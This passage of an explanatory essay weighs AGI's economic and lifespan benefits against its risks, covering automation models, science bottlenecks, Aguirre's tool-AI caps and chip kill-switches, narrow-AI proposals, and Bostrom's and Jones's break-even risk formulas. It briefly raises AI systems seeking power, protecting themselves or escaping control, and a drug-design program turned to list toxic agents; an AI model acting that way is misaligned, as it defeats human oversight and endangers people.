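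Coey also suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow as fast as companies invest in it, while the human workforce grows by about 1% a year. The model already includes machines that do people's tasks, so calling some of them workers would change little by itself. The distinction would matter if AI could soon do tasks that earlier machines couldn't.

Coey's objection about people and machines sharing a task is more relevant to near-term automation. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task. But a nurse who uses AI to spot dangerous drug combinations does the task better, and the task still needs a nurse. If AI helped people improve at the weak links by 1.5% a year instead of 0.5%, those links would hold the economy back less, even without being automated. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes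 them.

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest simulation. Past automation moved at a steady pace because each machine did one job, but a system that can learn almost anything might take over many tasks at once. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that are needed for growth. The remaining weak links would be things like energy supply, and most wouldn't involve human labour.

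The prediction depends on robots. Bayesian Investor expects machines that can do general physical work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and argues that the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Bayesian Investor bases this on the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and on some progress in robot dexterity. METR's measurements of task length come mostly from software, so they provide little evidence about physical work such as wiring a house. Driverless cars are a less encouraging precedent. Jones notes that people still do nearly all the driving more than twenty years after the US Defense Department's 2005 driverless race. Most of the work on driverless cars came before general-purpose AI, however, so robots could develop faster.

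People who expect 2.5% growth and people who expect 30% can therefore agree on most of the economics. They disagree about when machines will be able to do the tasks that only people can do now. Even when machines can do those tasks, AI can't create more land or natural resources, as the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* points out in Conversable Economist (2026).

### Bottlenecks in science

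Research matters more to this argument than most work does, because new ideas sustain growth. It also provides some early evidence about weak links. Suppose a project takes ten months, with four for reading, analysis and writing and six for experiments. If AI did the reading, analysis and writing instantly, each project would still take six months, so the laboratory could finish about 1.7 times as many projects (10 ÷ 6). Faster AI would not raise that number further unless somebody sped up the experiments.

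For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The scientists also reported a substantial need to check AI's output. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu said that discovery is still constrained by tasks that AI may not yet be very good at. Laboratory work seems to be one of them, as Hall (2026) reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

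*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of OpenAI's users, points to the same conclusion. It analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists followed up on AI's output after about a third of their requests. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most scientists.

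The seven-hour figure may be too high because it relies on people's own estimates of the time they saved, and the software developers in METR's trial got theirs badly wrong. Google and OpenAI also sell the products their researchers were studying. But an exaggerated saving would not explain why so many scientists have a growing backlog, and neither company has an obvious reason to invent a bottleneck.

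A longer list of untested hypotheses can be useful, but only if researchers can tell which ones are promising. A laboratory that can run ten experiments a year may then learn more by choosing the best ten ideas out of two hundred than the best ten out of twenty. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Validation is easier in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof, than in biology, where testing a new drug candidate still means waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover.

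### If AI does the research on AI

AI research might escape some of these limits. Much of it is writing code, running experiments on computers and interpreting the results, so AI could take over most of the work well before it could run a hospital or build a house. In his 2025 talk, Jones described a possible virtuous circle in which AI that can do most coding helps companies find better algorithms and design better chips, which give them still better AI.

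Jones and Tonetti's simulations don't include a separate loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In their model, better machines speed up research only by making the whole economy richer, which leaves more money for research in general, and that takes decades. An AI company that uses its own model as a researcher doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends on how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose AI researchers take twelve months to double the efficiency of AI software, and the improved software then helps with the next doubling. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the total time for all future doublings is

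12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

Suppose a technology's performance doubles in one year, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. In principle, it would double endlessly within five years, so some physical limit would have to stop it. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer because the easy discoveries have gone, performance doubles fewer than four times in five years. A modest difference in how hard the next idea is to find would decide which result the same technology produces.

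Weak links can also slow AI research. New algorithms need testing, and large tests need computing power, which needs chips, factories and electricity. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking as the last weak link. Even if AI carries out 99% of the work, people may have to oversee the remaining 1%. Economists disagree about whether such bottlenecks always prevent runaway growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews models of AI in research, describes one in which growth can still explode if automation advances quickly enough.

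Better AI software alone would not transform the economy. If Jones and Tonetti are right about the elasticity, even unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by about 19% to 78%. After that, growth would depend on physical work. Automating AI research would change the long-run result mainly by leading sooner to machines that can do the remaining tasks, such as capable robots. Growth might then follow the fast simulation instead of the slow one, or be faster than in either.

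Two savings that look the same in this year's statistics can have very different effects later. A tool that saves a programmer an hour a day adds about as much to output at an insurance company as at an AI company. The insurer's saving mostly makes insurance cheaper, while the AI company's may also bring forward its next model, along with that model's benefits and dangers.

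## Can most of the benefits be had without building AGI?

An insurer that wants cheaper paperwork doesn't need a model that can do AI research, even if the same company sells it both. If society could get benefits like cheaper paperwork without AGI, then AGI should be credited only with what it would add beyond the best alternative. Suppose AGI would lead to a cure for some disease in 2035, and researchers with good AI tools would find the same cure in 2042. If the disease kills 100,000 people a year, AGI would save 700,000 lives by bringing the cure seven years earlier. That is an enormous benefit, but it doesn't include the lives saved from 2042 on, because people would have had the cure by then anyway. If the tools would never have led to the cure, its whole value would count as a benefit of AGI.

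The best alternative to AGI is AI tools that keep improving beyond today's, though they would have drawbacks and dangers of their own.

### Aguirre's tool AI

Aguirre wants governments to stop developers from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He calls the systems that remain tool AI. They may be very capable, and may even have two of the three properties if their makers take enough care. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, he argues that such tools can deliver "(almost) everything humanity wants". He reasons that the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, so it can give them better tools and doesn't need a data centre full of artificial ones.

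He admits that cures would take longer this way and calls the delay a real drawback. He would accept it because people could still build AGI later if somebody found a safe way, and almost everyone would still benefit. The exceptions would be those who died of the diseases in the meantime.

To steer companies towards tools, Aguirre would apply the harshest laws to systems with the full combination. Their developers would face strict liability, paying for any harm even if nobody was negligent, and some executives could face criminal charges. Other systems would qualify for a "safe harbour" under more ordinary rules.

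| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | At driving | Existing regulation |
| Limited personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No | Lower liability |
| Adviser that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes | Lower liability |
| Full AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strict liability, licence required |

Aguirre would reinforce this with limits on computing power. Developers would report any model that used more than 10^25 calculations in training or runs at more than 10^18 a second. No model could exceed 10^27 calculations in total or 10^20 a second. The cap on total calculations was higher than anyone had reached when he wrote in March 2025. He thinks governments could enforce the cap because so few companies make the hardware. Only ASML makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of the chips. Each chip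 could carry a secret key and need regular permission to keep running, so a regulator could switch off a model by withholding permission. The regulator could also check where a chip is by timing its replies, since no signal travels faster than light.

The cap would become less effective over time, as Aguirre acknowledges. He cites a study that found that the computation needed to reach a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, a system that needs 10^27 calculations today would need about a hundredth of that in five years (2.5^5 ≈ 98), or about 10^25, which is roughly the level at which he would only ask developers to file a report. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would make it apply to more ordinary computers.

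The three properties are also hard to develop separately. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that improving one a lot tends to improve the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training models to plan poorly or to avoid questions about what to do. But a company whose customers want a model that plans well has little reason to weaken its planning unless the law requires it.

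### Von Wendt's narrower version

The German writer Karl von Wendt would give up more. In *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, which he wrote soon after a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, he proposes developing narrow AI systems instead of general ones. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so von Wendt sees no way for it to start seeking power or protecting itself. He thinks many such programs, working with people and one another, could achieve "almost anything", including new technologies.

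He concedes that a superintelligence whose goals matched ours could do things that no collection of narrow systems could, and that the collection might cost more to develop. He accepts both drawbacks because he doubts that anyone can make a self-improving AGI safe.

Von Wendt supports his optimism by pointing out that people have historically built specialised machines. Cars don't fly, and no appliance both cooks dinner and washes clothes. But in computing, one general machine replaced the typewriter, the adding machine and the filing cabinet, because writing new software was cheaper than building a new device for every task.

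### AI as a normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the largest benefits of AI depend on AGI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be transformative but to take decades, because someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and firms and laws have to change around it. These stages are slow, and a sudden improvement in a model's abilities doesn't shorten the later ones much.

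Some of the delay comes from the difficulty of getting the knowledge AI would need. Much of what a firm knows is unwritten, and privacy rules keep some of the rest from AI companies. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, and every society should limit how much these are sped up. Narayanan and Kapoor also question the evidence that people are adopting AI unusually fast. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. But computers were expensive, and the generative AI figure includes people who ask a free chatbot one question a week.

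*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that its forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Air traffic controllers, for example, still use mid-twentieth-century technology, even though better systems exist and the old ones are costly. On this view, a company that had AGI in its laboratory would not yet have produced much benefit, and society could gain a great deal from existing models just by learning to use them.

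People who expect faster change reply that AI, unlike electricity, might be able to install itself. As Sarma and colleagues describe their position, very capable systems might learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems of their own deployment. This is a serious objection to part of the argument. New employees pick up a firm's unwritten habits within months, and an AI system that learned as well would remove one of the main obstacles, though it still couldn't shorten a five-year clinical trial to one year.

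Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He added that he wasn't very worried about it. The year before, he and Kapoor had thought the field was nowhere close to it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now list the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the things society needs evidence about.

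### Four cases

Laboratory work to find the shape of one protein can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could, and by 2022 the company had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 2 can't write a letter or plan anything, and it is the best evidence that narrow AI can do important science. Its training took 128 processor cores about eleven days, or fewer than 10^22 calculations, so Aguirre's cap on training computation would allow a project 100,000 times as large. But AlphaFold 2 had about 170,000 structures to learn from, which laboratories had worked out over fifty years, and a clear way to tell whether a prediction was right. Few problems offer these advantages.

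Waymo's cars drive themselves and injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but driving is all they can do. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast driving with chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars took over two decades because a half-trained car can't be allowed to learn by crashing, so developers had to expand road testing gradually. A more general system would face the same limit unless it could learn enough from simulations. General models may still help with other parts of the work. In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving system built on Google's general model Gemini.

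Payroll programs and other narrow tools have done parts of office work for decades, but the recent gains come mostly from general models. One model can draft a letter, summarise a meeting and check a contract, and nobody could have collected separate training data for every such task. As long as a worker decides what to ask for and checks the answer, the model is tool AI in Aguirre's sense.

The larger gains come from handing whole jobs to AI. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, AI raises US GDP by 8.3% by 2030 in the substantial case and by 32.4% in the extreme one. If tools could achieve the first but only AGI could achieve the second, tools would deliver about a quarter of the larger gain and AGI the rest. A quarter may be too high, because even in the substantial case AI replaces the worker in 75% of its uses, but it also leaves out the gains from tools spreading further after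 2030. Still, Aguirre's "almost everything" is hard to defend as a claim about output over the next few years.

**Mathematical research.** Specialised systems led at first. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. A year later, general models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard. The general models of 2026 have done research, including the Navier–Stokes solution and the theorem on prime numbers. Mathematics now looks like one of the relatively few real-world cognitive tasks at which Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to far outperform people, as it has in chess.

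General models produced these proofs, but specialised models might have been able to as well. Companies moved their effort to general systems, so nobody knows how far specialised ones would have got. A model also needs very little freedom to act to do mathematics. It could search for proofs on a sealed computer and output only a formal proof, which a simple program can check. As long as the model stayed sealed, it would be tool AI even if it were a better mathematician than anyone alive.

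### One model or five thousand?

The main practical objection to narrow AI is its cost, as office work and mathematics suggest. Suppose, to use invented figures, that office work includes 5,000 kinds of task and a narrow tool for each costs $2 million to develop. The whole set costs $10 billion. A general model that costs $1 billion, plus $20,000 to adapt it to each task, does them all for $1.1 billion. And if automating a task is worth only $1 million, nobody will pay $2 million for a tool that does it, so people who rely on narrow tools lose that benefit.

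Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a "ladder of generality", on which each new method reduces the work of getting a computer to do something new. Language models, for instance, made translation apps almost trivial to develop. Such methods save less work when mistakes have serious consequences or the surrounding product is complicated. Social media recommendation systems, for example, use quite general learning methods but can still need around a million lines of ordinary code.

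The objection weakens von Wendt's proposal more than Aguirre's, because Aguirre would allow a general and capable model as long as it wasn't also highly autonomous. He would also like developers to combine simpler parts in ways that people can follow. This takes more engineering than training one huge network, but he expects his caps on huge networks to make the extra work worthwhile.

### Do everyday products pay for AGI?

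People who use AI for paperwork help pay for the next model. Their corrections also show developers where the current one fails, and their demand justifies more chips and data centres.

A firm that wants software to handle invoices from start to finish wants autonomy. If it has many kinds of paperwork, it also wants generality, and every firm wants fewer mistakes. Ordinary demand therefore pushes products towards the combination that Aguirre wants to prevent, even if no customer is interested in AGI.

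Money from everyday users matters less than it seems. Consumers worldwide were expected to spend about $14 billion on generative AI in 2025, while Aguirre put annual investment in AI at hundreds of billions. Businesses also paid for AI, but investors were mostly counting on future revenue. Aguirre thinks they hope for a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, which companies could capture by replacing workers. Cancelling a subscription in protest therefore removes almost none of the industry's funding, but a general loss of confidence in future sales could greatly reduce it.

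Money raised to build AGI has also funded narrow AI. DeepMind, which produced AlphaFold, the best example of narrow AI, was founded to build AGI, and describes its mission as solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else". If no one had pursued AGI, AlphaFold might have come later, though probably not much later, since David Baker's university laboratory published a similar program in 2021. But his team drew on ideas that DeepMind had already disclosed.

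Companies may lose interest in AGI if useful products are the way to make money, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw signs in 2025 that this might happen. They noted in their guide that OpenAI had designed GPT-5 mainly to be easier to use, and that its engineers were working with the tractor maker John Deere on advice to farmers about pesticides. That shift hasn't happened so far, since OpenAI went on to build much more capable models. Aguirre expects companies to invest in smaller, more specialised systems if the law caps the large ones. This is plausible, but it depends on governments passing and enforcing the cap.

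### Would competitors hold back?

A country or company that limits itself to tools may fall behind one that doesn't. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions on AI would constantly erode. The techniques for building AI are well known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that rivals can match the best models within months. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, governments would have to control who can publish a model or even use one, and they would need more such powers as the technology advanced. The US government once criminally investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software, but it later withdrew most of its restrictions on such software.

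Aguirre would answer that AI does have a physical bottleneck in its chips. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Kapoor and Narayanan are mainly concerned with the spread of abilities that some model already has, and catching up is much easier than leading. If a cap held everywhere, rivals would have no more advanced model to catch up with. But it would have to hold in at least the United States and China, and it would weaken every year as training became cheaper.

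Governments would find it harder to agree on banning AGI than on limiting climate change. A climate treaty still does some good if a few countries cheat, yet governments have missed many of their targets. A ban on AGI could fail if one country cheated, and that country would gain a large advantage over everybody else. Aguirre replies that the advantage is an illusion, because nobody could control what they had built. He argues that an AGI race between two countries would decide only "which nation superintelligence gets first". A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop, but one that thought it could keep control would not. Aguirre concedes that the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great".

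However, even an agreement that some parties evaded could delay AGI. Aguirre presents his plan as a way to gain years to learn how to build controllable systems, and a few extra years might be worth having even if the limits eventually failed.

### Narrow systems can be dangerous too

Speech recognition has already shown that a tool with one ability can help a government spy on its citizens. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* adds that a malicious expert could use a model capable in biology and little else to design a biological weapon. AI has so far improved unevenly, so the first society-wide disaster may come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre at everything else.

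A narrow program can be both useful and dangerous. In 2021, researchers at a small American drug company took a program that designed medicines and reversed one of its goals, so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it listed about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have had to make the substances. But the program wasn't general, and nothing in the table of liabilities above would have singled it out. Aguirre saw this problem and suggested stricter licensing for systems with expertise in certain subjects, such as virology.

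Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen defences at later stages of an attack. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. They point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws for years. Although anyone could download these tools, they became a normal part of defence because a system's owners can test it more thoroughly than outsiders can. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended.

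These dangers make tools less valuable, but they barely strengthen the case for AGI, because a system that can do almost all cognitive work can also do virology. AGI would be better than tools in this respect only if it helped defenders much more than attackers.

Aguirre recommends joining simple components into larger systems under human oversight, while von Wendt warns that interacting narrow systems might together start to behave like an AGI. They could be describing the same arrangement, except that in Aguirre's version people supervise what passes between the components. A company that removed those people to save on wages could turn Aguirre's safe design into the system von Wendt warns about, without improving any of the components.

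### How far can the two paths be separated?

Fields where specialised systems work well, such as protein prediction and driving, can progress without AGI. A ban on AGI would do them little direct harm, though they might lose some ideas and funding that come from general research.

In office work, the benefits can be separated from AGI only by limiting how people use a model. A firm can keep an assistant from sending payments or working overnight without supervision. But the firm sets these restrictions outside the model, so anyone who runs the same model with fewer of them gets a more autonomous system. The separation is even harder in research, because the reasoning needed to find a proof also helps in designing the next model. Running the model in a sealed system that returns only proofs would limit what it could do, but the owner could always remove those limits.

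Getting most of the benefits without building AGI is harder now than when Aguirre proposed it. He judged tool AI "probably manageable" as long as it stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025. The models now on sale are far more capable than those, so either the safe limit is higher than he thought or companies have already passed it.

If AI development stopped at today's models, most of their benefits would still be to come. Few firms have reorganised their work around AI, most roads have no driverless cars, and hardly any of the world's struggling pupils have a good AI tutor. People could spend decades putting existing systems to use, as they did with electricity. They would give up some of the fastest growth, and some discoveries would take longer with tools alone. Any discoveries that only AGI could make might never happen.

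## How much danger would the benefits of AGI justify?

If AGI could stop ageing and tools could not, anyone who died while the world relied on tools would lose far more than a few points of economic growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to spread the fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, now argues that this loss could justify a very large risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the common comparison between building AGI and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

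Bostrom takes a person-affecting view here, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count people who might come to exist, and it leads to very different advice.

### Bostrom's rule

Someone who faces the same chance m of dying every year can expect to live another 1 ÷ m years, so a yearly risk of 2.5% means forty more years. Multiplying those years by their quality, q, gives quality-adjusted life expectancy. Let 0 mark life without AGI and 1 mark life after a successful launch, and let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

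(1 − x) × q1 ÷ m1 > q0 ÷ m0,

which is the same as

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0).

| What AGI brings | Years left without it | Years left with it | Quality of life | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An end to ageing | 40 | 1,400 | Same | 97% |
| Twenty more years | 40 | 60 | Same | 33% |
| Slightly easier days | 40 | 40 | 1% better | 1% |

Forty years is roughly the world's life expectancy (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). People would live about 1,400 years on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07% a year. Nobody knows whether AGI could achieve that, but the first row doesn't require certainty. If a successful AGI had only a 10% chance of ending ageing and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, people could expect 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77%.

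The old argument about everyday tasks holds in the last row. Improving everybody's life by 1% would take a great deal of automated dictation and form-filling, yet it would not make up for a risk of universal death above 1%, which in expectation would kill more than 80 million of the people now alive. AGI would also add less than a 1% improvement, because existing tools can already do much of this work.

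Tools could also reduce the number of years AGI adds to people's lives. Suppose better tools alone would give people 55 more years and AGI would give them 60. The break-even risk would be 1 − 55 ÷ 60, or about 8%. If AGI would instead give them 1,400 more years, the break-even risk would be about 96%. So the case for accepting a large risk depends almost entirely on the hope that AGI would do something about ageing that tools can't.

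### How long to wait

Launching today and never launching are not the only choices, because researchers may be able to make AGI safer while everyone waits. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and shrinks at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is p0 × e^(−rt). Each year of waiting costs the average person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. It is worth waiting as long as the risk falls each year by more than about 2.5% times the chance that a launch would succeed. The delay that gives the longest life expectancy is

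t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) ÷ (m0 − m1)],

or no delay if this comes out negative. The table applies the formula to lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years.

| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
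| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and it soon stops being useful if safety work is very fast, because little risk is left to remove. This is why, in the model, it is better to launch at once when the risk is 50% and shrinks each year by only 1% of its current level. A year's delay would lower the risk by half a percentage point, while the average person would have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year.

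Bostrom tries several changes to the model. When the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 10% a year, the original model gives a best delay of 9.4 years. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the delay grows to 11.3 years, because most of the 1,400 years then count for little. If life after AGI is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. Even if life after AGI were infinitely good, people should wait about 3.6 years to improve their chance of reaching it. Bostrom also finds that people who value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth should wait somewhat longer.

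Better medicine would mean fewer people die while waiting for AGI. If narrow AI helped doctors halve the death rate, the best delay in the same case would rise from 9.4 to about 15 years. In a more extreme example from Bostrom, people become confident that deaths from ageing will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait fifty years for AGI with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten. So even on Bostrom's assumptions, Aguirre's proposal to develop tools and postpone AGI becomes more attractive if the tools produce good medicine.

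The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once a company has the finished system, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with safety work, so Bostrom expects rapid progress on safety for some months, then slower progress as the easier problems run out. He advises developing AGI quickly, then holding it back for a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In another version of his analysis, the developers don't know how risky the system is and test it repeatedly. Their best policy is then to launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, so testing helps only if they are willing to act on the results.

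This advice works only if somebody can stop at the right moment. A company that has raced to AGI may have rivals a few months behind it, and Bostrom admits that they would limit how long it could wait. He also says a pause could backfire if it came too early and discredited later ones, drove the work into secret or military programmes, or became permanent.

### How much is extra income worth?

Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who helped build the model of automation and weak links, has studied the same choice with income in place of lifespans. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year while society uses it, five times the usual growth rate. Each year of use also brings a 1% or 2% chance of human extinction. He made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

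Jones uses what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. At an extinction risk of 1%, the expected loss from another year of using the AI is worth 0.01 × 6 = 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should continue. At 2%, the expected loss is 12%, so society should never start.

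We can use the same figure to convert income into the quality of life in Bostrom's rule, and so estimate how much extinction risk the gains from near-term automation would justify. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, 6% more consumption makes life about 1% better. Acemoglu expects AI to raise US GDP by 1–1.5% over a decade. If all of that reached consumers and lasted, it would justify a one-time extinction risk of only about 0.17–0.25%. Even the 8.3% rise in the substantial scenario by Korinek and colleagues would justify only about 1.3%.

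Larger gains don't justify proportionally larger risks, because extra income loses value as people get richer. Economists describe how fast this happens with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. Society should keep using Jones's AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. The table shows what that means at a yearly risk of 1%.

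| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If γ is 2, a life with infinite income would score only 7 on a scale where an average American life today scores 6. By Bostrom's rule, an immediate rise from 6 to 7 would justify a 14% risk (1 − 6 ÷ 7) if incomes would otherwise stay the same. Jones assumes that they would otherwise grow by 2% a year, which closes half of that gap and lowers the justified risk to about 7%.

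### What if AI also makes people live longer?

In Jones's second model, society takes the whole extinction risk at once and then grows faster permanently. He also assumes that the AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
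|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than going from 10% growth to infinite income does, because very rich people gain little from more money but as much as anyone from another year of life. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units", since both affect how long people live, so he can compare them directly. Most of the 29% in the middle row comes from longer life alone.

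Jones doesn't choose a value for γ, but he finds the results at 1 or below unappealing, because society would then accept any risk short of certain annihilation in return for infinite income. Values above 1 are common in economics. At 2 or 3, even a complete transformation of the economy would justify only a few per cent risk of annihilation unless it also lengthened people's lives. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that longer lives matter most, though Bostrom's break-even risks are much higher because he assumes 1,400 years of life rather than 200 and, in the basic rule, gives distant years full weight.

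The extinction model treats the AI's danger as fixed. Jones acknowledges that spending on safety might reduce the danger, and that waiting for this might be better than using the AI immediately. Tom Houlden added safety progress and ordinary growth to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (2024). After he corrected a coding error in August 2025, a pause was the best choice in the model under some assumptions.

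### Who takes the risk, and who gets the extra years?

Theאcceptable risk differs between people, which averages obscure. Suppose AGI gave everybody twenty more years. By Bostrom's rule, a person with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, while one with sixty left should accept no more than 25%. He adds that the sick and the poor also have less to lose from an early launch. He thinks society should launch sooner if it gives extra weight to people who are badly off, as many moral views do. Jones likewise finds that people on low incomes gain more from growth and so have more reason to take the risk.

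That argument assumes that the poor would get the benefits. Suppose the treatment for ageing reached only 1% of people and everyone else lived as long as before. Average life expectancy would be 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 ≈ 54 years, so a launch would still raise the average at any risk below 25%. But 99% of people would bear that risk without living any longer. Bostrom sets aside most questions about how AGI's benefits would be shared, so his rule can't show that a launch would be good for the people who most need it.

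Bostrom notes that the risk in his rule could stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill, as well as for the chance of it killing everyone. Some critics raise the problem that, on the first reading, the rule would justify killing 97% of people at random so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everybody would call that monstrous, even though it is better than the original gamble in one way, because the survivors could rebuild. A defender can reply that deliberately killing people is worse than letting a dangerous technology go ahead, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. That is a reason to distinguish the two cases, but a defender who gives it concedes that expected lifespan can't be the only thing that matters.

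The rule also treats death as the worst possible outcome, but living under an AGI that obeyed a dictator or kept people alive in misery could be worse. In the case where AGI would bring twenty more years, suppose a tenth of failures led to forty years of life so bad that each year cancelled out a good one. The break-even risk would fall from 33% to about 31%. The medicine that makes a good outcome so valuable would also prolong these bad lives, and if they lasted 1,400 years, the break-even risk would fall to about 10%.

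In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's model maximises. He expects that most would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000. Launching anyway on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalism, and a 95% chance of killing everybody would be hard to justify that way.

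A surgical patient can refuse the operation, which endangers nobody else. Nobody could opt out of a launch of AGI, so Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes consent look more important. He could answer that delay needs consent too, since people who are dying now have not agreed to wait. But nobody imposed the causes of their deaths, whereas a company that launched a dangerous system would be imposing the risk. Häggström's majority would still leave the minority facing a risk it had voted against, but it would at least take the decision away from a few executives who stand to profit from it.

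Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that a full judgment would have to include much that he left out. He leaves the impersonal view, for example, to future work, and Häggström calls the passage where he does this "a kind of deniability clause". Häggström thinks that someone with Bostrom's influence should answer for publishing this half of the analysis first, because policymakers may remember the conclusion and forget its limits. His criticism is a good reason to quote the 97% only with the assumptions behind it, though it doesn't show any mistake in the calculation.

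### What about future generations?

People who care about their grandchildren, or about humanity's survival, have a further reason to wait. Bostrom suggests that affection between relatives roughly cancels out, since the young want their grandparents to live to see AGI and the old want their grandchildren to be safe. He doesn't include concern for people not yet born.

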